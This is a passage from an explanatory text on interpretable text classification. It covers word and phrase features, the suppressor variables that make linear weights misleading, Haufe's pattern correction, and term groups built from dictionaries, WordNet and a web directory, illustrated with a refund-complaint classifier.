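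Phrases are also very numerous. A text of T words contains T + 1 − n sequences of n words (n-grams), or T(T + 1)/2 sequences if we count every length. The nine-word refund message therefore contains 45. For a million words, Suvanto puts the total at more than 500 billion. Longer phrases also appear less often in new texts, so a classifier easily overfits them. Designers therefore stop at two or three words and discard rare phrases. Even after discarding bigrams that occurred fewer than three times, Wahde and colleagues had 3,986,146 left, about eight times the number of single words that met the same minimum.

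A bigram that passes the cut-off matches only its exact wording. The feature "not late" does not match when a customer writes "never late" or "not at all late".

### When words beat phrases

Early researchers hoped that phrases would work better than single words, since a phrase is usually less ambiguous than the words in it. The classic test is *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction for Text Categorization* (Lewis, 1992). Lewis used 21,450 Reuters newswire stories from 1987, and people had assigned each story zero or more of 135 financial topics. He trained on the 14,704 stories dated 7 April or earlier and tested on the 6,746 later ones.

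Lewis compared four kinds of features. The first was single words, of which 22,791 remained after he removed stop words, numbers and words that occurred in only one training story. The second was 32,521 simple noun phrases, each made up of a noun and the modifiers directly before it, which a program marked after tagging parts of speech. The third and fourth were clusters of words and clusters of phrases, which he formed by pairing features that were each other's nearest neighbour, based on how they related to the topics. For each topic, he ranked the features by mutual information and kept the top ones, varying the number. The classifier estimated the probability of a topic from the presence or absence of those features, on the assumption that they occur independently of one another.

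His measure was the breakeven point, the highest value at which precision and recall are equal.

| Features | Best number per topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | breakeven point of 0.65 |
| Word clusters | 10 | no better than words |
| Noun phrases | about 180 | substantially worse than words |
| Phrase clusters | 90 | no significant gain over phrases |

Lewis argued that phrases failed because they were rare and because the same thing can be phrased in many ways, which together outweighed their lower ambiguity. With phrases, the classifier needed far more features to tell stories apart. Some phrases were also poor clues to what a story was about. The clusters of phrases looked mostly accidental. One paired "federal reserve chairman paul volcker" with "private consumption", and another paired "same-store sales" with "santa rosa". He had about 1.5 million phrase occurrences, but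 many phrases were still too rare for the program to measure which ones behaved alike.

He was more surprised that ten words per topic worked best, despite the thousands of training stories. To check for overfitting, he ran the classifiers on their own training stories, where they did only slightly better than on new ones. This made the independence assumption a likely cause, since each added feature increases the chance that two features carry the same information. The estimates for weakly related words may also have been too unreliable to help. On a second collection, 1,500 mostly translated documents from a US government monitoring service, 15 words worked best and the breakeven point was 0.48.

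A person could read an entire classifier of ten words per topic, so the result was good for interpretability. But the classifier was less accurate than a system of hand-written rules that Lewis cites, which reached about 0.90 on a different and possibly easier set of Reuters stories after nine and a half person-years of work. The best number of features also seems to be this small only for his type of classifier, since later linear classifiers have kept improving with hundreds of thousands of features. His results don't count against the repair of the refund message, because he replaced words with phrases instead of adding phrases to words, and he used only noun phrases, which "not late" is not.

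### Patterns from a parser

Fürnkranz and colleagues tried phrases that capture how the words in a sentence relate. A program called AutoSlog-TS analysed the grammar and produced patterns with an open slot. From the sentence about the Carnegie Mellon student, it extracted "I am …", "… is student", "student of …" and "student at …". It joined "student" and "at", which are three words apart in the sentence, because the phrase beginning with "at" describes the student. Such a feature is still trackable, but a reader who searches the page for "student at" will find nothing and has to follow the grammar to confirm the value.

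The researchers had 8,282 pages in seven categories, including students, courses and a large "other" category. They trained on pages from many universities and tested on one they had left out, repeating this for four universities. One of the learning programs, RIPPER, produces rules such as "if the page contains these words, it belongs to a student".

At low recall, where RIPPER identified only about 5% of the 1,091 relevant pages, adding the patterns to the words raised precision by about ten percentage points, to more than 90%. For example, the highest-confidence rule using words alone required "my", "student", "am" and a seven-digit number, probably a telephone number. It matched 163 pages, of which 5 did not belong to students. With patterns available, the corresponding rule replaced "am" with "… is student" and matched 137 pages, all of which belonged to students.

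Patterns were precise when they applied, but they applied too rarely to replace words or improve the classifier as a whole. About 4.5% of the pages contained no pattern, and with patterns alone RIPPER found a much smaller share of the relevant pages. Its overall accuracy was 77.8% with words, 74.5% with patterns and 77.1% with both, while answering "other" for every page would have scored 73.8%. Most of the gain in precision came from student pages, and the categories with fewer examples hardly benefited.

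Bigrams need no parser, so Fürnkranz and colleagues tested them too. They worked about as well as patterns in a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes independence much as Lewis's classifier did. They worked less well in RIPPER's most confident rules. There were 872,275 bigrams, compared with 116,990 patterns, and the bigrams made less sense to a reader. The three best bigrams for staff pages were a person's name, a fragment of a university's web address and "in japanes". All three may have helped predict staff pages in the training data, but none gives a reader a reason to think that a page belongs to a member of staff.

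### Patterns with gaps

Francisco and Castro allow gaps between words without using a parser. Their "discriminatory expressions" are sequences of words that must occur in a given order but may have other words in between. For example, "not … late" would match both "not late" and "not at all late". An expression may include stop words to make it more specific, but it cannot consist only of stop words.

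The program looks for expressions one training text at a time. It ranks the words in the text by a score that rises with their frequency in the target category and falls with the number of other texts that contain them. It then tests each word as a possible expression, which must match a minimum share of the category's texts and have a minimum share of its matches come from that category. If an expression is common enough but not precise enough, the program adds another word and tests again, up to a maximum length. Each accepted expression becomes a feature that records whether the expression is present in a text.

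In the main experiments, Francisco and Castro used four collections of short texts, mostly tweets, and limited every method to nine features, reasoning that people can hold only about seven items in mind, give or take two. With logistic regression, the average F1 score was 0.59 for expressions, 0.49 for words chosen by chi-squared and 0.55 for the best of the other methods. Beyond about 20 features, the other methods caught up overall.

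Decision trees, which classify text through a series of yes-or-no tests, were much smaller with expressions. In one comparison, they averaged 27 end points, against 95 with chi-squared, but their F1 score was slightly lower (0.57 against 0.60). The paper calls such models more comprehensible, but it measured only their size and did not test them with readers. All of these scores are modest, so nine expressions may be easy to survey but too few for a useful classifier.

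Allowing gaps in a phrase introduces a new kind of error, because the pattern can match words that don't belong together. With single words alone, the complaints classifier gives "I am not happy, my refund is late" a score of 2.1 and a probability of 0.89. If the designer had used "not … late" instead of the bigram, at the same weight of −1.9, the pattern would also match this message. The score would fall to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, so an obvious complaint would barely be classified as one. A reader could still confirm that the feature's value is correct by its definition, since both words appear in the right order. But the feature doesn't capture that "not" modifies "happy", which a parser is designed to identify.

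### Recent n-gram classifiers

Wahde and colleagues returned to plain n-grams with far more data than the early researchers had: 13.6 million sentences, of which 9.7 million served for training. Their classifier starts each weight at

(count in written texts − count in spoken texts) / (total count)

which lies between −1 and 1 and which a reader could verify with two counts. Training then adjusts the weight by the average error over the feature's occurrences. Dividing by the number of occurrences keeps common words from drowning out rare ones.

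The accuracy of 0.953 on the speech task came from using single words and bigrams together. Single words alone gave 0.943, compared with 0.922 for logistic regression on the same features, and adding three-word sequences made the results slightly worse. The best network, the compact language model DistilBERT, was about two percentage points more accurate than the version with bigrams. DistilBERT took about 60 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the n-gram classifier took minutes on a desktop computer.

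The classifier has four and a half million features, but a sentence of 20 words involves at most 39 of them. A web page displays the whole calculation for one sentence, colouring each word by its weight and drawing brackets around the bigrams, above the line for one category and below it for the other. Keeping only features that occurred at least 100 times reduced their number to 219,376 and lowered the F1 score only from 0.956 to 0.953.

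Readable features also show what such a classifier relies on. "Yeah" was nearly 200 times as frequent in the transcripts as in the Wikipedia sentences, the kind of difference one would hope for. But "relegation" and "footballer" were among the strongest signs of written text, and they have more to do with what Wikipedia covers than with how people write. Wahde and colleagues caution that the texts come from only a few sources and that accuracy may be lower elsewhere. DistilBERT may have used the same shortcuts, but nobody could have found them by reading its weights.

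Suvanto and colleagues have since used the method to look for undisclosed use of language models in the British and Swedish parliaments. For each country, they took 1,400 texts written before 2022, had a language model summarise them, and had models write new texts from the summaries. They then trained classifiers to tell human paragraphs from generated ones, using single words and bigrams as features. The F1 scores were 0.940 for English and 0.969 for Swedish. In texts from the first test period, before chatbots were publicly available, the classifiers wrongly flagged one complete text in each country.

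In the latest period, which runs to April 2026, the researchers flagged at least one paragraph in 15% of British statements and 9% of Swedish motions. The figures for the first period were 2.4% and 1.0%, so some of the recent cases are probably false alarms, but false alarms at that rate are far too few to explain the rise. The researchers chose a transparent classifier because an accusation of this kind needs reasons that others can inspect. They concede that a neural network might have been slightly more accurate, but they did not test one. The closest comparison for this method is therefore still the two-point gap from the speech task, and DistilBERT is small and old by current standards.

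### How much text an explanation should point to

Often no short list of words explains why a classifier flagged a politician's text as generated. Suvanto and colleagues examined one generated sentence that scored 13.6, where a score of 0 or more counts as generated. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8. Six further substitutions, such as "allies" for "partners" and "vital" for "constructive", lowered it to 2.9, still above the threshold. The score came from many small contributions, and some words in the sentence lowered it.

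A reader who saw only the top three words might wrongly conclude that the sentence would have passed as human-written without them. Suvanto and colleagues worry that lists of supposed telltale words discourage people from using perfectly good ones. "Constructive", for instance, counted strongly towards a machine author, but it also occurred in a human text that the classifier labelled correctly. Pointing to a single word may be exactly right for short sentences, however. Wahde and colleagues found that one or two features can determine how a short sentence is classified, and that short sentences were more likely to be misclassified.

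Buckmann and Hill's small test with whole grammatical phrases suggests that larger units may suit readers better in longer texts. A linear classifier over words can offer both larger and smaller units because contributions add up. A display can show one total for each sentence and let the reader open it to see the words and phrases inside. In the refund message, adding the three confusing entries for "late", "not" and "not late" would replace them with a single −0.2.

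Totals for each sentence are exact only if every contribution belongs to a single sentence. A bigram that spans two sentences belongs to neither. Presence features cause a similar problem when a word appears in more than one sentence. If a customer writes, "My last refund was late. This one was not late", the word "late" has the value 1 and contributes 1.4 once, so the contribution can't be traced to either sentence. With counts, each sentence has its own 1.4. A designer who wants to explain verdicts sentence by sentence should therefore use counts and exclude phrases that cross sentence boundaries.

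## Why the weight of a readable feature can mislead

Weights and contributions record what a classifier calculated, but readers tend to treat them as facts about the world. A manager who sees that "late" has a weight of +1.4 will probably conclude that customers who write "late" are more likely to be complaining. The weight means that the presence of "late" adds 1.4 to the score, which is true by construction for a linear classifier. Showing that messages with "late" are more often complaints than messages without it requires separate evidence, such as the earlier table that counted complaints with and without the word.

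*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the same distinction between two meanings of "importance", influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the label. It rejects the common inference that a feature with influence must also be related to the label. The inference fails because training fits all the weights together, so each weight is the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. In a model of house prices from the textbook chapter *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm*, the number of bedrooms gets a negative coefficient. This does not mean that houses with more bedrooms sell for less, because the coefficient compares houses with the same living area, and houses with more bedrooms usually have more area.

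### Words that always occur together

Some customers write that they are "sick and tired" of waiting. Suppose "sick" and "tired" always occur together in the training collection, and the best total weight for the pair is 2. Each training message's score stays the same however the 2 is split between the words, so only the penalty on large weights can make one split better than another.

| Weight of "sick" | Weight of "tired" | L2 penalty (sum of squares) | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) |
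|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split, so training gives each word a weight of 1. An L1 penalty is the same for every split with no negative weights, so the outcome depends on incidental details, such as the order in which the program updates the weights. If "sick" gets a weight of 2 and "tired" gets 0, "tired" disappears from the list of selected words even though it is just as closely related to complaints, so a word's absence from the list doesn't show that the word is irrelevant.

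The splits are no longer equivalent when a customer uses only one of the words. "I am tired of waiting" gets a contribution of 1 under the L2 penalty and anything from 0 to 2 under the L1 penalty. In each case the weights describe the classifier correctly.

Real words seldom overlap this perfectly, but when they nearly do, a few messages can determine which word gets most of the weight. Overlap also makes lists of features harder to read. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for spurious shortcuts in text classifiers, presents each feature as a list of words. Three of its top ten features for a collection of short film-review sentences include "great", along with "excellent" in one, "lovely" in another and "spectacular" in the third. A reader has to check all three to see how "great" affects the classifier's prediction.

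### Selected words that change with the sample

Many people use the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, to find out which variables matter. The lecture slides *LASSO, Elastic Net, and Cross-Validation* describe its output as "a short list of what matters". If that description were right, the lasso should select mostly the same variables from two samples of the same population.

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, used the lasso to predict the values of 51,808 American homes from 150 variables. They chose the strength of the penalty on a random tenth of the homes, then randomly divided all the homes into ten groups and fitted a lasso to each. They kept the penalty fixed so that any differences would come from the samples rather than the tuning. The selected variables changed from group to group, but the accuracy of the predictions barely did. Cameron (2019), in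 *Machine Learning in Economics*, explains that the lasso finds the right prediction but not the "correct" variables, especially when the variables are correlated.

*Textual Analysis in Real Estate* adds agents' comments from property listings to a house-price model, fits it with the lasso and related methods, and treats the weights as the "implicit prices" of words and phrases. Adding the text reduces pricing error by more than 25%, which is good evidence that the comments contain information about value, but much weaker evidence for the price of any one word. If agents who mention granite worktops nearly always mention steel appliances too, the lasso could assign the whole premium to "granite" in one sample and to "steel" in the next, with no loss of accuracy.

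### Words that cancel other words

In the repaired refund classifier, the large negative weight of "not late" mostly canceled the weights of "not" and "late". A weight can even cancel the effect of something unrelated to the label, such as message length. Suppose a classifier counts "not" and "the", which both appear more often in longer messages. The count of "the" depends only on length, and the count of "not" equals the count of "the", plus 2 if the message is a complaint.

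| Message | Count of "not" | Count of "the" | "Not" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short complaint | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Long complaint | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Short thank-you | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long thank-you | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The best weights are +1 for "not" and −1 for "the", because subtracting the count of "the" from the count of "not" removes the effect of length. With an intercept of −1, every complaint scores 1 and every thank-you scores −1. "Not" alone would rank the long thank-you above the short complaint. "The" is unrelated to the label, since it occurs three times on average in both complaints and thank-yous. Yet it contributes −5 to the score of the long complaint, and a reader would naturally take the word as a sign of a satisfied customer.

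Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example with brain recordings, where one sensor picks up a signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. They also construct a case where the sensor without the signal needs twice the weight of the sensor with it. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for the informative sensor, 0.04 for the other and 0.92 for the best combination of the two. So neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows how a feature relates to the label.

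Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to all linear models and to other simple models that people call intrinsically interpretable. They argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about, though they allow that a short list of features leaves less to investigate. The erasure test does not catch the problem because it checks only the claim about the model, not the claim about the world. Removing a suppressor does make predictions worse, and in the example, deleting one "the" raises a message's score by exactly 1, as its weight implies.

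This makes it harder to audit word weights for bias. An auditor who finds a weight on a customer's first name knows that the name affects the score, but not why. Haufe and colleagues make this point about hiring in their 2024 paper, where a model may use sex, a protected attribute, as information about the candidate or to remove differences between the sexes from another feature. A weight of zero doesn't rule out bias either, because a correlated word may carry the weight instead, as "sick" did for "tired".

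### Haufe's correction

Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to turn the weights of a linear model into numbers that do describe how features relate to the signal. For a classifier with a single score, the formula is:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / variance of the score

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. The matrix contains the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. If the four messages in the table are equally common, "not" has a variance of 5, "the" has a variance of 4, their covariance is 4, and the variance of the score is 1.

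pattern for "not" = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

pattern for "the" = (4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The correction gives the suppressor a pattern value of zero. It also removes the arbitrary choice between "sick" and "tired", because each word gets a pattern value of 0.5 however their total weight is split.

The weight of "not" is how much the score rises when the count of "not" rises by 1 and nothing else changes. Its pattern value is how much higher the count of "not" is, on average, in messages whose score is higher by 1. Readers can use the pattern to learn what complaints are like, but they need the weights to follow a verdict. Pattern values can't replace the weights in a display of contributions, because multiplying them by the feature values and adding up the results would not give the score.

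Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. For logistic regression, the correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The correction raised it to at least 0.96 in every case. The penalties helped somewhat, but having few non-zero weights did not protect against suppressors. The simulation was a severe test, since the distracting signal made up 60% of the data and the real one 10%. It does not show how often large suppressor weights occur in text classifiers.

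The correction is easy to compute for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would need a matrix of 2.5 billion entries, but the designer can get the same result without the matrix by calculating the covariance between each word and the score. For ordinary least-squares regression, however, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which the designer could have found by counting, without training a classifier. An inaccurate classifier also makes the pattern less accurate, because its score contains noise, and features related to that noise get non-zero values.

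*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. In its example, three features equal s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses d to remove the d terms from the other two features before multiplying them. Methods such as LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model around it, assign importance to d, while the paper's method, PatternLocal, assigns it none. The example uses random numbers rather than text. For text, Haufe and colleagues (2024) pointed to a gender-balanced dataset that lets researchers measure how well explanation methods perform.

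### Words that follow the label only in the training collection

Suppose the company collected its 1,000 training messages during a courier strike in December. "Christmas" occurs in 50 of them, and 45 of those are complaints, compared with 155 of the other 950. A logistic regression with this one feature and no penalty would give "Christmas" a weight of 3.8, the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds of being a complaint. A year later there is no strike, and 10 of 50 messages with "Christmas" are complaints, the same proportion as in the other messages, so a model fitted to that year's messages would give the word a weight of 0.

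Haufe's correction does not help here, because "Christmas" really was associated with complaints in the training collection, so its pattern value would be high too. The association no longer held the following December. The footballers in the speech classifier and the header words in newsgroup collections may have the same problem, and checking this requires texts from another time or source.

Recent explanations of neural text models contain many words that need such a check. *DocXEval* (2026) collected the words with the highest importance scores in models that process scanned documents, and stop words dominated in every dataset and task. In one dataset, "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" ranked highly for several categories at once, so they are unlikely to be good clues to any one of them. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) lists the top-scoring words in some negative film reviews. The top word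 was "director" rather than "terrible" in a review that blamed a "terrible flick" on its director, and "10" in a review with a rating of 4/10.

"Director" could be an accident of the training collection, a suppressor, or an error by the explanation method, and a reader cannot tell which from its score alone. The right response depends on which it is. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses watermarks in images, which a model may use either as a shortcut to the label or as a suppressor. A model that uses the watermark as a shortcut will probably get worse on images without one, but a model that has learned to cancel it will not necessarily do so. In the complaints classifier, the designer should remove "Christmas" and keep "the", even though a reader would find both weights strange.

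### Refitting, grouping and reporting associations

A designer can expose unstable weights by refitting the classifier on many random samples of the training texts and reporting how often each word gets a non-zero weight. If "sick" gets one in 52 of 100 refits and "tired" in the other 48, a reader can see that they are substitutes. But if ten words are interchangeable, each might get a non-zero weight in only ten refits and look unimportant. Mullainathan and Spiess warn that the bootstrap, the usual way of drawing such samples, is known to fail in many cases where the data also determine the strength of the penalty.

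A stable weight doesn't prove that a feature is related to the label, either. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the misleading weights on sensors with no signal were highly stable across repetitions and would have passed a test of statistical significance. The weight on "Christmas" would also stay stable when the model is refitted, because every sample comes from the same December.

Grouping deals with substitutes more directly. The designer can count "sick" and "tired" as one feature with a weight of 2, or use the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties. *Regularization in Practice* (Cunningham, 2026) describes it as selection plus grouping. With the two penalties in equal parts, the total penalty is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 3 for weights of 2 and 0, so the tie disappears and both words stay on the list. But a program that groups words by correlation alone might well merge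 "not" and "the", which have a correlation of 0.89 in the table above. The merged feature would be the sum of their counts, which is 10 for the long thank-you and 4 for the short complaint, and the difference that separated the two kinds of message would be lost.

Reporting each word's weight alongside its association with the label would help a reader with all three problems, provided the designer also measures that association on later messages.

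| Word | Weight | Link with complaints in training | Link with complaints in later messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| sick | +2 | positive | positive |
| tired | 0 | positive | positive |
| the | −1 | none | none |
| Christmas | +3.8 | positive | none |

A table like this can still mislead when words matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a formal example of two features that show no importance when examined one at a time, although each matters once the other is known. The same can happen with complaints. Suppose customers send four kinds of message equally often: that a parcel arrived broken, that it has not arrived, that it was not broken, or something that includes neither "not" nor "broken". Only the first two kinds are complaints. Half the messages with "broken" are therefore complaints, as are half of those without it, and the same goes for "not". A classifier that also has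 the phrase "not broken" as a feature can label every message correctly, with weights of +2 for each word, −4 for the phrase and an intercept of −1. The table would then show "broken" with a weight of +2 and no link with complaints, just as it would show a suppressor. The designer would have to read some of the messages to find out that "broken" is a good reason to expect a complaint unless "not" comes before it.

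## Groups of related terms as features

A term group treats several words or phrases as one feature, so rare expressions such as "overdue" do not each need their own weight. Suppose the designer of the complaints classifier replaces the feature "late" with a group called DELAY, which has a weight of +1.4 and takes the value 1 if "late", "delayed" or "overdue" occurs. In the word model, "overdue" has no weight, so the message "My parcel is overdue" gets a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, and the model misses the complaint. The group adds 1.4, which raises the score to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71.

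Grouping terms makes the trace longer. A reader has to go from the verdict to the group, then to the member word that triggered it, then to the passage. The last two steps matter because a word's meaning can depend on its context. In another customer's message, "I am writing about my late father's account", "late" means "dead".

| Step | Overdue parcel | Late father |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | complaint, 0.71 | complaint, 0.71 |
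| Group | DELAY, +1.4 | DELAY, +1.4 |
| Member word | overdue | late |
| Passage | "My parcel is overdue" | "my late father's account" |

A clerk who saw only the group's name would think both customers had mentioned a delay. The word model highlighted "late", which made the mistake obvious. A display can keep this advantage by printing the matched word beside the group's name, as in "DELAY (late): +1.4".

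Bekkerman and Allan (2003), in *Using Bigrams in Text Categorization*, contrast groups with phrases. A phrase matches only when all its words are present, so it is never more common than any of them. A group matches when any member is present, so it is at least as common as its most frequent member, and training has more messages from which to estimate its weight. Grouping also avoids splitting weight arbitrarily among synonyms. However, every member gets the same weight. A customer who writes, "I know my payment is overdue, sorry," also gets a score of 0.9, and the classifier cannot learn, however much training data it has, that "overdue" often refers to the customer's own bills.

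Someone or something also has to decide which words belong together, and the likely mistakes depend on who or what does.

### Dictionaries written for other texts

A dictionary here is a list that assigns words to named categories. Harvard's General Inquirer has 182 categories, including "positive", "weak" and "pain". The 2015 version of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which experts compiled mainly for research on psychology and social interaction, has 6,548 words in 85 categories. A program counts the words from each category in a text and passes the counts to the classifier. Anyone with the list can repeat the count, and a designer who uses somebody else's list cannot change it unnoticed to get a better result.

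Counting the words in a text that appear on a list can misrepresent the text even when the count is correct. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied Harvard's list of negative words to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "board" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the negative words counted. "Vice" is on the list, so every mention of a vice-president increased a report's negative word count.

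Words like "tax" occur in the vast majority of reports, so they mostly add noise. "Mine", "crude" and "cancer" are more dangerous because they tend to identify a company's industry. A classifier with a large weight on "negative words" might in effect be recognising mining companies, even though its display attributes the classification to a pessimistic tone.

Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words for finance, including "felony", "restated" and "misstatement", which the Harvard list lacks. They sorted the companies into five groups by the share of negative words in their reports. With the Harvard list, the groups showed no pattern in stock returns over the four days from the filing date. With the financial list, there was a strong pattern of lower returns in groups with a higher share of negative words. A version of tf-idf weighting removed most of the difference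 between the two lists, though its values are harder to check than counts.

A list that suits its field can also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the negative words on the financial list became less negative over time in annual reports. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year a word was removed from a category. To trace old classifications, a company therefore has to save the dictionary version it used along with the classifier's weights.

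Dictionary counts lose a lot of information, too. In *SENTECON*, Lin and Morency (2023) used counts for 52 LIWC categories as the input to a linear classifier. It correctly labelled 67.8% of sentences from film reviews and 76.7% of complete reviews, compared with about 50% for guessing. For emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, its accuracy was 46.5%, slightly worse than always choosing the most common emotion.

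### Thesauri and the height of a concept

WordNet, a database of English, groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each set to a more general one, its hypernym. "Beef" and "pork", for example, share the hypernym "meat". A program can therefore group words at any level of generality without a list written for the task.

Scott and Matwin (1998), in *Text Classification Using WordNet Hypernyms*, tried this in an early study. Their program made three passes through a collection of texts:

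1. It tagged each word with its part of speech.
2. It looked up every noun and verb in WordNet and listed the synsets that contained them, along with more general synsets. It dropped any synset with fewer than one occurrence per 20 texts.
3. For each text, it divided the number of occurrences of each remaining synset by the number of words in the text. This "hypernym density" was the feature value.

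The height parameter h set how many steps up the hierarchy the program went from each word. At h = 0, "beef" counted only towards the synsets that contain "beef". At h = 1, it also counted towards "meat", and at h = max, it counted towards every more general synset above it.

The program counted every sense of each word without trying to determine which one the writer meant. Related words in a text were expected to share the relevant synset and so raise its density above that of the others. *Harnessing the Expertise of 70,000 Human Editors* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2007) gives an example of the irrelevant senses that this method has to outweigh. When the words of a sentence mentioning the Joint Chiefs of Staff were looked up in WordNet, the senses for "joint" included a body part, a cut of meat and a marijuana cigarette.

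Scott and Matwin compared the synsets with a bag of words on six tasks, each with two categories. They used the rule-learning program RIPPER and measured error by tenfold cross-validation. For the synsets, they tried heights from 0 to 9 as well as h = max.

| Task | Error with words | Lowest error with synsets (height) | Error with synsets at h = max |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: livestock or gold | 1.75% | 1.75% (0) | 2.38% |
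| News: corn or wheat | 3.87% | 4.84% (0) | 6.13% |
| Folk songs: murder or marriage | 30.23% | 16.00% (9) | 22.04% |
| Folk songs: politics or religion | 32.64% | 31.04% (4) | 34.45% |
| Newsgroups: history or taxes | 19.92% | 13.11% (9) | 14.36% |
| Newsgroups: microbiology or neuroscience | 37.86% | 36.43% (2) | 40.00% |

The Reuters news stories left almost no room for improvement, since their writers use a restricted vocabulary that often includes the words in the category names. Folk songs use archaic and metaphorical language and may never name their subject, so two songs about murder can have few words in common. Using synsets as features nearly halved the error on murder and marriage songs. Keeping only nouns and verbs, or using density instead of presence, made no significant difference by itself, so the gain came mainly from the hypernyms.

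The 16.00% figure is somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 11 heights compared on the same test texts. A designer who chose h = max without comparing heights would have got 22.04%, which is still a large improvement. Both figures are much worse than human performance. When the researchers classified 200 of these songs by hand, they disagreed with the official labels on about 1%.

The rules also became much shorter. For history and taxes, the synset rule in one round of cross-validation was:

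if the density of "possession" is below 2.9, the message is about history; otherwise it is about taxes

WordNet's "possession" covers words such as "ownership", "asset" and "liability", which people use when they discuss taxes. Seven of the ten rounds produced nearly the same rule based on "possession", while the rules based on individual words varied widely from round to round. In one round, the word rule had seven alternative conditions built from 12 words, including "tax", "century" and "war" but also "any", "if" and "roth", and it made twice as many errors on the test messages as the "possession" rule.

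This is a good argument for groups, but it rests on one pair of rules, and Scott and Matwin did not test comprehensibility with readers. The short rule is also harder to trace than it looks. It assigns a message to history because possession words are scarce, so a reader can't point to a passage that explains the decision. To check the density, the reader would need to know every word that WordNet places under "possession" in any sense. The method also keeps only nouns and verbs, so it would discard the adjectives "late" and "overdue", which the complaints classifier depends on.

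The hierarchy brought little improvement on two tasks. Many political songs use religious language, and at h = max the rules relied on abstract synsets such as "social group", which may have been too general to distinguish a hymn from a parody of one. WordNet also lacked words used in the scientific newsgroups, such as "kinase", "retrovirus" and "neuroscientist". The researchers added missing words by hand, but the hierarchy was so shallow in these fields that moving up a few steps merged microbiology with neuroscience.

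Later work got more consistent gains by keeping the words and adding the concepts. *Text Classification by Boosting Weak Learners based on Terms and Concepts* (Bloehdorn and Hotho, 2004) did this for Reuters stories and medical abstracts. The best combination raised the F1 score, averaged over 50 categories, from 0.728 to 0.751 on Reuters and from 0.426 to 0.455 on the abstracts. The best results on both collections included concepts up to five steps above the word, though Bloehdorn and Hotho warn that including concepts that are too general blurs the representation. But the classifier was harder to read than a one-line rule because it combined up to 200 single-feature tests for Reuters and up to 1,000 for the medical abstracts.

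### Concepts from a web directory

Gabrilovich and Markovitch found that up to half of the distinct words in their test collections were missing from WordNet, including many proper names and technical terms. They instead used the Open Directory, in which volunteers had sorted more than four million websites into about 600,000 categories. Their program downloaded a sample of pages from each site and selected the most characteristic words for each category. It then compared these words with each word, sentence and paragraph of a text, and with the whole text. After each comparison, it added the ten best-matching categories and the broader categories above them as features. A selection step kept only the added features that helped predict the labels.

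One Reuters story belonged to the category "copper" but barely mentioned copper. It discussed a joint venture between Teck and Cominco, companies whose names never appeared in the training stories for that category. Three word-based classifiers got it wrong. The names appeared on websites in the directory's mining categories, so the program added the feature "Mining and Drilling", and the story was then classified correctly. Context also helped with ambiguous words such as "ties", which led to categories such as genealogy in "blood ties" and to neckties in "silk ties".

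These features raised the breakeven point only from 0.925 to 0.930 on the ten largest Reuters categories, but from 0.813 to 0.842 on film reviews. Small categories gained most, with the average for one set of ten industry categories rising from 0.335 to 0.420. The gains were often larger when the program had only a headline, so these features may also help with short customer messages.

Surprisingly, the whole directory usually worked better than the branch on the relevant subject, such as business for business news. The directory program uses general knowledge more selectively than a fixed dictionary, which counts "vice" as negative wherever it occurs. The program considers the surrounding words and then discards features that don't predict the labels, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson of the financial word lists.

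A wrong match can still be hard to understand. A sentence quoting Cominco's spokesman, Don Townson, produced the feature "Marketing and Advertising/Consulting/Sales", partly because the directory listed a firm called Townson & Alexander Consulting Services. To discover this, a reader would have to trace the feature to the matching words, and then to the website where the program learned them. The website is not part of the text, and may since have changed or disappeared.

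Even a useful feature can have a misleading name. A film review mentioned that the screenwriter had also written *Blade Runner* and *12 Monkeys*, and the program added the feature "Good Films", which helped to label the review favourable. A reader would take the name as evidence that the reviewer liked the film, but the sentence praises two other films.

### Clusters that follow the labels

Dictionaries and directories depend on people to sort words or websites by meaning, while a clustering program forms groups from the texts themselves. In distributional clustering, which Bekkerman and Allan used, the program puts words in the same cluster if their occurrences are spread similarly over the categories.

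With only two categories, a word's distribution can be described by one number, the share of its occurrences that fall in complaints. In the earlier collection of 1,000 messages, this share is 0.6 for "late" and 1 for the courier's name, which occurred in only three messages. If "overdue" occurred in two messages and both were complaints, its share would also be 1. A program that compared only these shares would group "overdue" with the courier's name instead of with "late".

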